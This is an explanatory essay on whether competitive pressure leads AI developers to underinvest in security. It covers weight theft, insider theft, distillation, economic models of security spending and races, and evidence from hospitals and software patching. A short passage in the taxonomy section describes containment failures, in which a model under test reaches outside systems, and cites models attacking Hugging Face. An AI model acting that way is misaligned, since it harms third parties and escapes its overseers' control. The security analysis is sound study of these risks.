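# Does competition make AI developers neglect security? The evidence from their breaches

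## What AI developers have to protect, and how haste could weaken it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete on speed, and they hold things that criminals, rival companies and foreign governments want. Many people worry that a company hurrying towards its next release will put off the security work that would have kept an intruder out. But competition could also strengthen security, because a company with close rivals has more to lose from a theft and so more reason to pay to prevent one.

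It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, mostly because there is little data. Developers rarely publish what they spend on security, so outsiders cannot compare spending with the strength of competition. Only some breaches become public, because a company may never notice an intruder who copies files quietly, or may notice and prefer to keep it private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider information gap. Developers know what safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. The report also reports no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, which is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have been detected and disclosed.

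### What a developer holds, and who wants it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, called them a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief can exploit them directly. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

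Stolen weights differ from most stolen goods because the owner cannot get them back. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. Anyone with the copied file and enough suitable chips can run the model or copy it again. A developer can change a stolen password or close a customer's account, but it cannot disable a copy on someone else's machines, and a court order does little against a foreign intelligence service. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a thief could use the copy for AI research or misuse it on a large scale without any of the developer's safeguards. Some of those safeguards are separate from the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, describes classifiers, which are programs that check the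 inputs and outputs of its released models and block prohibited hacking work. A stolen model loses value only as newer models overtake it.

Training methods and source code interest rivals most, since a good method improves the next model as well as the present one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, mentions that the US Department of Justice charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court has since convicted the former engineer. Criminals can also search source code for flaws and for keys that programmers left in it by mistake.

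Rivals can get part of what they want without accessing the weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation can be done through the ordinary product, so it is a poor test of how well a developer guards its servers, but it is decent evidence of how much competitors want what is on them.

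Customer data attracts criminals, who can sell it or demand money for not publishing it. It also attracts spies, who want to read what officials and company staff type into chatbots. Credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in to one another, are useful to every kind of attacker because they give access to other systems and data.

Developers also have to protect access to their unreleased models. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains and tests many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Such a model may be more capable than anything on sale, and testers often work with versions that have weaker safeguards, which makes access attractive to a state or a criminal group even without the weights. The weights of an internal model are probably no easier for outsiders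 to steal than those of a public one, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, but a powerful internal model increases the damage that a malicious employee can do.

### Five kinds of security failure

The following incidents have different causes, and haste would affect them in different ways, though news reports tend to call them all "breaches" or "leaks". The examples concern an imaginary developer called Larkfield.

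- A breach is access to a company's systems, data or models by someone not authorised to have it. Criminals trick a Larkfield engineer into giving up a password and read customer records.
- An exposure is confidential material that the company's own mistake leaves open to outsiders, whether or not anyone takes it. Larkfield puts a folder of internal documents on the web without a password and closes it a week later.
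- Theft by an insider is the taking of confidential material by someone whose job gives them access to it. A Larkfield researcher copies training code to a private drive before joining a rival.
- A supplier breach reaches a company through a contractor, vendor or shared software package. Intruders break into the firm that runs Larkfield's help desk and take its customers' messages.
- A containment failure occurs when an AI model under test reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it from. A Larkfield model finds an open internet connection during a hacking exercise and logs in to a stranger's server.

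One incident can belong under several of these headings. An exposed key may let a criminal in, and a containment failure at one company can be a breach at another. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

Haste leads most directly to exposures, since one unchecked setting on launch day is enough to cause one. In a supplier breach, the missing safeguard may be at a company outside the AI race, and the developer is responsible only for how carefully it chose the supplier and how much it let the supplier see. The risk of insider theft depends on how many people can copy each asset. Insiders have valid credentials and know the systems, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out, so they can skip the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. They can also sabotage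 a developer's work. The same report cites a news story about an intern who allegedly tampered with a model's training. Tight limits on staff access would help against both theft and sabotage, but they also hinder researchers who are trying to work quickly.

### Two standards of underinvestment

A company can spend too little on security by two standards. It can spend less than would best serve its own interest, or less than would be best for society. The second standard includes external harm, which is the part of a breach's damage that falls on people other than the breached company.

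Suppose a safeguard costs C per year, including the cost of any delay, and lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by p. A breach would cost the company L and everyone else E. The company gains from the safeguard if pL is greater than C, and society gains if p(L + E) is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose the safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 3%, so p is 0.02. If a breach would cost the company $300 million, the safeguard saves it an average of $6 million a year, so a manager who rejects the safeguard is acting in the company's financial interest. If outsiders would lose another $700 million, the total average saving is $20 million a year, and the safeguard is worth its cost to society. If the company's own loss were $600 million instead, the safeguard would save the company alone an average of $12 million a year, and rejecting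 it would be a mistake for both the company and society.

"Underinvestment", used without qualification, means falling short of society's standard. The distinction between that standard and the company's own interest matters because the remedies differ. A company that misjudges its own interest may correct itself after a scare or after hiring a better head of security. One that judges its interest correctly but still leaves outsiders at risk has no such reason to change, so someone else would have to give it one through liability, regulation or public money.

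There is some reason to think that the two standards differ in AI. Bengio and colleagues treat the gap as a typical market failure because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient reason to reduce them. Their argument covers AI risks in general, but it applies fairly directly to stolen weights, since the victims of a misused model may never have dealt with its developer. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". They add that no company can deal with state attackers alone. Several of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations, as they disclose. These arguments don't measure how far actual spending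 falls short, but they give a reason to expect a shortfall by society's standard, even for a developer with no rivals.

### From competition to a breach

The claim about haste is narrower, namely that competitive pressure makes security worse than it would otherwise be. Competitive pressure here means what a developer expects to lose if its models come out later or improve more slowly than its rivals'. For this pressure to lead to a breach, rivals must be close enough that delay would hurt the developer, someone must skip or postpone a safeguard to save time, and an attacker or a model under test must then get through the gap.

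The early steps are easy to believe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document Anthropic prepared for investors ahead of its share offering. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by the company's standards and connected it with a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. Mowshowitz also reads the document as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. This is one commentator's interpretation, and it doesn't estimate how much money Anthropic would lose from a month's delay, but a company in that position clearly has reason to fear falling behind.

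Better security can take time as well as money. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta (2026), summarising that report in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that such measures could slow model development. Assessors had placed both companies at or below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. The higher levels are difficult for anyone to reach, so the placing alone does not show whether the companies were unable to do better or unwilling to because of competition.

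Evidence that costly delays lead developers to skip safeguards is limited. Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of what has already happened.

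Anthropic provides a substantial counterexample to the simple claim that competition makes developers neglect security. By its own account, it began a company-wide effort in early April 2026 to strengthen its defences, and let this take precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did all this while competing with other developers, and most of it before the incidents of July.

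This account is Anthropic's own, given a month after embarrassing incidents, and it can also support the other side of the argument. Anthropic says it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it. Because these are familiar precautions, listing them as improvements suggests that they were absent or incomplete before April, though Anthropic does not explain why.

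The company's stated reason for the effort suggests a second way that speed can weaken security. It had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses" because its newest model was a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle, and it kept adding infrastructure. A security team can do all its planned work and still fall behind if the company adds servers, agents and valuable models faster than the team can protect them. A fair test of the haste claim has to detect this kind of delay as well as deliberate shortcuts.

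### Three questions for each case

Three questions separate breaches that count as evidence about competition from breaches that merely happened to AI companies.

1. Was a known safeguard missing or late?
2. Was time or competition the reason?
3. Did the gap contribute to the breach?

A safeguard counts as known if it was standard practice at the time or the company's own staff had asked for it. It counts as late if what it should protect was already in use without it.

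A yes to the first question alone shows only ordinary error. Investigators who look hard enough at almost any breach will find a precaution that would have helped, partly because they know in hindsight where to look. Hospitals, retailers and town councils also leave databases open, though they aren't racing to release models. If Larkfield leaves a folder open to the web, the cause might be haste, but it might equally be a confusing settings page, a badly trained employee or a budget cut unrelated to rivals. An email in which a manager cancels the security review to launch before a competitor would suggest that competition was the cause. So would a clear enough pattern of such lapses in the weeks before major releases.

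The third question helps avoid a different mistake, which is blaming a breach on neglect that did not cause it. Suppose Larkfield did postpone stronger logins for its engineers to keep a launch date, and intruders then came in through the help-desk firm, where those logins would have made no difference. Competition would have lowered Larkfield's security without causing this breach, so the case would be evidence of neglect but not of harm resulting from it.

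The second question will be the hardest to answer, because the reason for a missing safeguard usually exists only in internal messages and people's memories. The accounts that become public come from people with something at stake. Executives may prefer to blame a single human error, and an employee who left in anger may blame competition for everything. Where no reason is recorded, the right answer is "unknown", and many such answers would not show either that competition is harmless or that it is to blame.

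## Why competition can lower security spending, and why it can raise it

Economists treat security as an investment that a company makes now to reduce its expected losses to intruders later. Competition can change both the cost and the benefit of that investment, but part of the underspending that people blame on competition would exist without it. The simplest case to start with is therefore a company with no rivals.

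### How much one company should spend

Much of the later literature builds on a model from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company holds some information, and an attack on it would succeed with probability v if the company spent nothing extra on protection. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z,v). L is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that an attack comes at all. A company that cares only about averages then chooses z to maximise

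[v − S(z,v)]L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it pays. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company should therefore stop at the point where one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly a dollar. It could make itself safer by spending more, but it would pay more than the extra safety was worth to it.

That point depends on how quickly spending reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb calculated it for two families of functions. In the first, S = v/(az+1)^b, where a and b measure how much protection a dollar buys. In the second, S = v^(az+1). For both families, the best amount to spend is below 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it did nothing.

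The simplest member of the first family is S = v/(az+1). With v = 0.2 and a = 1 per $10 million, the first $10 million of spending halves the chance of a breach, from 20% to 10%. The best level of spending, z, is (√(avL) − 1)/a. If an attack is certain and a breach would cost the company $1 billion, it should spend about $35 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to about 4.5%. If a breach would cost $10 billion, it should spend about $131 million, which lowers the chance to about 1.4%. These amounts are 17% and 7% of the expected loss without protection, well under the general limit. For this function, the share never exceeds 25%.

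Now suppose a breach would do $10 billion of harm, nine tenths of it external. The company stands to lose $1 billion, so it spends $35 million on security, while the best amount for society is $131 million. The company underinvests by a little under $100 million, and competition does not cause this. The underinvestment adds roughly $300 million to the expected harm. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), made the same argument about the private sector as a whole.

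The 37% limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but call for spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition allowed Willemson to raise the figure close to 100%. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% result to a large class of functions. Nobody knows which function describes an AI developer, so the 37% figure is not much use for judging whether a particular budget is too small.

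Some of the model's other limits matter more here. Gordon and Loeb leave out catastrophic losses, because a company that might not survive a breach would pay more than the average saving to avoid one. They also assume that a company can buy protection in small amounts. Protecting weights may not work like that, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing developers' security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. If the fixed cost is high enough, the company may do best to spend nothing. Finally, this standard model of security spending treats everything as happening at a single moment, so it leaves out first-mover advantage and the cost of delay, which are what people worry about most when AI companies race.

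In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, the best amount to spend on protecting an asset first rises and then falls as the asset becomes more vulnerable. In one of their examples, a company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. At the high end, the asset is almost impossible to protect, so spending achieves too little to be worthwhile. If model weights are that hard to protect from the most capable states, a developer might sensibly defend them against criminals and do little extra against states. That could be the right choice for its shareholders even if theft by a state would do the most harm to everyone else.

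A growing company also has to increase its security spending to keep up with its use of AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes a company's best spending on defence as proportional to how much AI it deploys. The amount per unit of AI rises with the AI's capability and the size of the loss from a breach. A company that doubles its use of AI should therefore double this part of its security budget, and spend still more if the AI has also become more capable. Anthropic appears to have fallen behind in this way, since it admitted that its exposure had grown faster than its defences.

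### What customers cannot see

Competition rewards good security only if customers can recognise it. Cambridge's Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), explained this problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would at first pay about $2,000, the average value, but nobody sells a good car at that price, so the good cars disappear from the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

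Competition can lower security spending when customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, because the careful developer has higher costs but no advantage in attracting customers. A customer can compare two chatbots' answers in an afternoon but has no practical way to find out whether an intruder could copy the models' weights. Public promises are an incomplete guide because only some developers have made them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

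*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), from the Bank of Canada, models companies that try to attract clients by signaling how much they invest in security. In the model, these companies still invest too little. A regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum level of investment, or the law can correct it by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to the companies.

One objection is that sellers may not know how good their security is either. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a reply to Anderson, cites a survey of corporate security chiefs in which nearly every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. It calls this a market for silver bullets, in which buyers and sellers are both guessing how good the security is. I think this is at least partly right for AI developers, since a company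 that has never noticed a theft can't easily tell whether its defences are good or it has just been lucky.

Spending is also a poor measure of protection. Anderson compared American banks, which had to prove a customer wrong in a dispute over a cash-machine withdrawal, with banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks spent more on security but became careless and suffered much more fraud. The American banks spent their money more effectively because they bore the losses.

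Independent inspection could help customers, but Anderson was sceptical of inspections that the seller pays for, since a seller can choose the most lenient inspector. Even a perfect inspection might do little to protect model weights. A business customer has good reason to care whether intruders can read its data, but if someone steals the weights, the customer's service continues and most of the harm falls on the developer and third parties. Customer pressure should therefore improve the protection of customer data more than that of weights.

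### Sell first, fix later

Anderson also gave a reason why software companies release products before securing them. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, cost a lot to develop but little to copy, and are hard to replace. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so arriving early is a large advantage. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational.

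Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First Fix Later*, modelled the choice between releasing a product early with more bugs and releasing it later with fewer. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people or a million install it, so a company with a large market can release a buggier product early and fix it later at little cost per customer. When they added a competitor to the model, the company with the more valuable product always released it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also invested more in fixing them.

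This partly supports the claim that competition lowers security at launch, but customers are not necessarily worse off. In the same model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because customers also lose by waiting. The published version, *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), keeps that result. An early release with known flaws can be better if the flaws are minor and the company repairs them quickly.

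AI developers mostly run their models on computers they control and sell access, so they bear more of the cost of defects than a company that sells software for customers to install. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares the two kinds of seller and finds that the company that runs the software itself, despite bearing more of that cost, does best by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them. Yet it may still end up with fewer defects than would be best for society.

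"Fix later" does not work for stolen weights, because a patch can block future intruders but cannot recover a copy already taken. The argument for early release is therefore much stronger for a flaw in a chatbot's settings page than for a flaw in the systems that hold the model.

### Two companies competing for customers

*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) examines how two companies with competing products respond to each other's security. Each company chooses a level of security σ between 0 and 1, roughly the share of its vulnerabilities that it fixes, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Some customers are savvy, meaning they can see how secure each company is and take it into account. A corporate IT department is the typical example. The others ignore security but suffer just as much from a breach.

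Hackers gain h for every customer of a company they break into. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − σ, so a company with a share n of the market offers them an expected reward of h(1 − σ)n. Hackers' own costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they attack whenever the reward exceeds the cost. The number of attacks is therefore also h(1 − σ)n, and multiplying it by the success rate gives the expected number of successful attacks:

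h(1 − σ)²n

The number of successful attacks on a company is proportional to the square of its remaining vulnerabilities, because security both discourages attacks and defeats some of those that come. Halving the vulnerabilities therefore cuts successful attacks to a quarter. At the same level of security, a larger company suffers more successful attacks because it is a more valuable target.

If the companies compete on price, both spend too little on security, partly because they do not bear all of their customers' losses and partly because better security leads to lower prices. At a poorly defended company, each new customer adds to the expected damage from attacks, so the company has less reason to cut its price to win customers. A price cut also attracts fewer customers, because savvy ones hesitate to join a popular but insecure service. Better security removes both of these reasons not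 to cut prices, which reduces profits. Each company can foresee this and holds back on security to avoid a price war.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of the customers are savvy, and set the company's damage from a successful attack, each customer's loss, the hackers' gain per customer and the cost of security all to 1. De Cornière and Taylor's formulas then give a security level of about 0.37, while 0.6 would be best for the companies and customers together. Successful attacks are about two and a half times as common as they would be at that best level. If every customer is savvy, the security level falls to 0.33, because better-informed customers strengthen the link between security and prices. In an earlier version of the paper, de Cornière and Taylor (2021) therefore concluded that certification schemes could be counterproductive under price competition.

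This result depends on customers who move between the two companies. If better security mainly brings in people who would otherwise have bought nothing, a larger share of savvy customers can raise security, though companies still spend too little on it. The number of companies also matters. A monopolist with a valuable enough product chooses the best level of security, because it can charge customers for the losses they avoid. A second company makes security worse, but a third weakens this effect, because each company's security then has less influence on its rivals' prices. In the basic version of the model, the similarity of the two products makes no difference.

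Companies funded by advertising, by contrast, have no price to protect because their users pay nothing, and they can use better security to take savvy users from a rival. Security increases when more users are savvy, when users' losses are larger and when the products are more similar. If each user brings in enough revenue, the companies can spend more on security than is best for themselves and their users, because some of the spending only moves users from one company to the other.

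The best fine therefore depends on how companies make money. Under price competition, a fine equal to customers' losses is too small, because it does not remove the incentive to avoid a price war. In the numerical example, a breach costs a company's customers 0.5 in total, but the fine has to be about 1.4 to produce the best level of security if customers receive no compensation. For companies funded by advertising, making the company compensate its users in full is enough, and the best fine never exceeds their losses. De Cornière and Taylor add that, under price competition, a fine can increase the total damage if most customers are savvy, because those customers take fewer precautions of their own when they expect the company to take more.

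AI developers sell subscriptions and access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs use the model. This looks like price competition, often for savvy business customers, and in that case companies spend too little on security. But if developers keep their prices fixed for long periods and compete on the quality of their models, a fixed subscription fee works the same way as advertising revenue. Better security then cannot start a price war, and it may win customers. The advertising case also covers free users whom a developer funds through advertising or in the hope that they will subscribe later. A single developer can be in both positions at once.

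A bigger difficulty with applying De Cornière and Taylor's model to weights is that its hackers want something that grows with the number of customers, such as customer data. A thief who wants weights cares how capable the AI model is, so a small developer with an excellent model may be a better target than a large one with a mediocre model. If the danger does not grow with each new customer, both brakes on price-cutting disappear, and so does the special reason to avoid security, leaving only the ordinary problem of external harm.

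De Cornière and Taylor's standard for the best level of security also counts only the companies and their customers. If a criminal used a stolen model to attack a hospital that wasn't the developer's customer, the standard would leave out the hospital's loss. A developer could therefore spend "too much" by this standard and still spend less than would be best for society.

### A race for the technology

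Developers also compete to reach new capabilities first, where time matters more than price. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and r, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its ability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity e, which is 0 if they don't mind another team succeeding and 1 if they mind it as much as a disaster.

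Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/r. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains xse/r. The cost is the added risk of disaster if it wins, which is x/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

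s = r/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With r and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution.

Adding competitors can make a race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than precautions. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With r = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. But teams' knowledge of their own ability can make a race more dangerous. With r and e equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's ability and 67% if each knows its own.

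More recent models also have mixed results. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the contest for the prize from other reasons to move fast, such as some of the danger falling on others. Gan also reports a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry with more developers puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. Gan summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race forever if the risk of disaster is low and do not race if it is high.

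These models are about accidents, whereas a theft of weights harms the careless developer first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, research creates a common risk of disaster, so a careful developer shares the benefit of its care with everyone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts corners keeps what it builds. When theft is possible, a developer with poor security may win the race and then lose the result to a competitor. That risk gives it a selfish reason to be careful about security that it may not have for other kinds of safety.

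*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rushing to gain a lead is worth less if rivals can steal it. Even operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could erase much of a developer's lead. The paper treats this argument as inconclusive because developers might improve their security enough to prevent such attacks reliably. Gekker and colleagues, however, warn that stolen weights could wipe out years of advantage and make racing worse, presumably because the victim would hurry to get ahead again.

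A developer can also give away information by behaving responsibly. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn those who would have to defend against it. The warning also reveals the laboratory's progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to provoke a rival, while a confidential channel can reduce the problem. The model is not about breaches, but a developer might hesitate to disclose one for similar reasons, especially if the details showed what the intruders were looking for.

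There is also a little experimental evidence about such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but riskier. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they fell behind. They were not running companies, and the choice was not specifically about security. If developers behave the same way, those that are behind will be most tempted to skip safeguards. The leader has the most to lose from theft, so competition could lower security at one company and raise it at another.

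### When a safeguard pays for itself

An invented case shows how the two effects can offset each other. A developer is considering a security programme that would reduce the chance of someone stealing its weights from 10% to 3% over the life of a model. A theft would cost the developer $20 billion, so the programme saves it an average of 7% of $20 billion, or $1.4 billion. The programme itself costs $0.5 billion, and it also delays the next release. (These costs are made up, and the real cost of protecting weights could be very different.)

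| Situation | Loss from theft | Average saving | Programme plus delay | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are far behind | $20 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion + $0.6 billion | Yes, by $0.3 billion |
| Delay loses customers to rivals | $20 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion + $2 billion | No, by $1.1 billion |
| A close rival could also exploit the stolen model | $40 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.5 billion + $2 billion | Yes, by $0.3 billion |

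If a theft would cost $20 billion, the developer can accept a delay that costs up to $0.9 billion. That is about five days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although a late release would cost a company only part of its sales. In the second row, the delay is too costly for the programme to be worth having, which is the usual story about haste. In the third row, the delay is the same, but a theft would do so much more damage that the programme is worth having again.

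Because the programme lowers the chance of theft by only 7 percentage points, each extra $1 billion in the cost of delay is offset only by about $14 billion in extra losses from a theft. For a less effective programme, the offsetting loss would have to be even larger. Competition is therefore more likely to lower spending on safeguards that are slow and only modestly effective, and more likely to raise spending on those that developers can add without delaying a release.

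A close rival may not double the loss. A rival with similar models gains little from weights it could soon match, and one that is far behind may lack the chips or customers to use them. The loss is probably greatest when a rival is far enough behind to need the model and strong enough to sell it. If the thief is a criminal group or a state that wants the model for its own use, the number of commercial rivals may barely affect the developer's loss.

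The costs and benefits to society also differ from those to the developer. If a delay only moves $2 billion of business from one developer to another, most of that cost is not a loss to society, and the programme in the second row may be well worth having even without counting external harm. But some of the $40 billion in the third row may also be business that moves to a rival. One developer could therefore overspend on security to protect its market position, as de Cornière and Taylor's advertising companies do, while another underspends because it fears delay.

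Managers may also weigh the risks of delay and theft unevenly. They can see a missed launch date, whereas a theft is uncertain and might go unnoticed for years. That would push them towards speed even when security is the better investment. A recent scare could push them towards security instead. Whether competition raises or lowers security on balance is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between developers and between safeguards.

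## What other industries show about competition and breaches

Economists have tested the effect of competition on security mostly in American hospitals and the software industry. Hospitals that face more competition tend to have more breaches. In software, one group of researchers found that competition speeds up security fixes, while another researcher found that it slows them down. None of this work covers AI developers, but it gives some idea of when each effect is likely to be stronger.

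### Hospitals

*Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, 2012) counted about 200 reported data breaches at US hospitals between 2006 and 2011 and compared 380 local markets. Hospitals suit this research because patients mostly choose among nearby ones, which makes it fairly clear which hospitals compete with each other.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market. A market with one hospital scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with four equal hospitals scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. A higher score means less competition. The average market scored about 4,000, so many patients had only a few hospitals to choose from.

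Each additional 100 points was associated with about 5% fewer breaches, after controlling for the number of hospital beds, population, income and how long state law had required hospitals to disclose breaches. Going from five equal hospitals to four adds 500 points, which corresponds to roughly a quarter fewer breaches.

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals with more rivals move money from data protection to things patients can see, such as medical services and comfortable rooms. As evidence, they show that hospitals in competitive markets were more likely to train junior doctors or to have links with a medical school. This evidence is modest, because teaching hospitals tend to be in big cities for reasons unrelated to competition.

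Hospitals may be no more attentive to security when they are the customers. Marti (2024) found that healthcare providers do not appear to choose their technology for its security. They rely on their purchasing groups or copy the local market leader, and respond little when a product's vulnerabilities become known. Patients are unlikely to be more attentive than these professional buyers.

The main weakness of the hospital study is that it compares different places instead of following the same places as competition changes. Competitive markets may also have more complicated computer systems, or more journalists looking for breaches. The estimated effect of a 100-point change was about 9% with no controls, 5% in the main analysis and just under 4% when the researchers allowed for market size more flexibly. Because the estimate shrank as they added controls, unmeasured differences might explain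 some of the remaining effect.

The number of hospitals in each market might also explain some of the result. Gaynor and colleagues counted breaches per market but did not control for this. If every hospital had the same chance of a breach, a market with four hospitals would have 20% fewer breaches than a market with five, even if competition had no effect on security. Larger hospitals do have more breaches, which offsets part of this difference. Gaynor and colleagues also analyzed individual hospitals, which avoids the problem. Those results pointed in the same direction, but only the estimate with the fewest controls was statistically significant. I would treat the study as a reason to take the haste claim seriously, but not as a reliable measure of the effect's size.

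Newer research partly supports this. *The Impact of Competitive Threats from the Product Market on Data Breaches* (Cao, Cheng and Liao, 2023) examined breaches from 2005 to 2018 and found that companies facing greater competitive threats were more likely to have one. Companies with a chief information or technology officer were also more likely to have one, which may be because such officers are better at noticing breaches. Competition could also affect how many breaches companies notice, as well as how many happen.

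Hospitals seem more likely to be breached around the time of a merger, even though mergers reduce competition and so, on Gaynor and colleagues' results, should eventually reduce breaches. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, compared hospitals from a year before to a year after a merger with hospitals whose mergers were still at least two years away. The chance of a breach was about 6% in the first group and 3% in the second. Hacking increased most, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Much of the increase came before the deal closed, when the hospitals could not yet have begun combining their computer systems. Clement argues that news of the merger attracts hackers, and that incompatible systems create new weaknesses once the hospitals start to combine them.

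### Software repairs

Software companies regularly publish patches for security flaws, so researchers can measure how long each repair takes. The same flaw often affects several companies' products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that many companies shared with flaws that few shared, and found that competition led to faster patches. Companies that shared a flaw affected one another's patching speed even if they were in different markets.

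An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), measures two separate effects. Competition from rivals that sell similar products brought patches forward by an average of 52 days, because customers can compare a slow company with its rivals. The risk that another company would patch first brought them forward by about 24 days. The first patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against the customers of any company that has not yet patched.

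*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the opposite for web browsers. It examined 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which researchers had reported a flaw to a browser's publisher. Publishers took about 100 days on average to release a patch. They were about five days faster when they had one fewer competitor, although this advantage shrank for a publisher with more than 40% or 50% of the market. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018.

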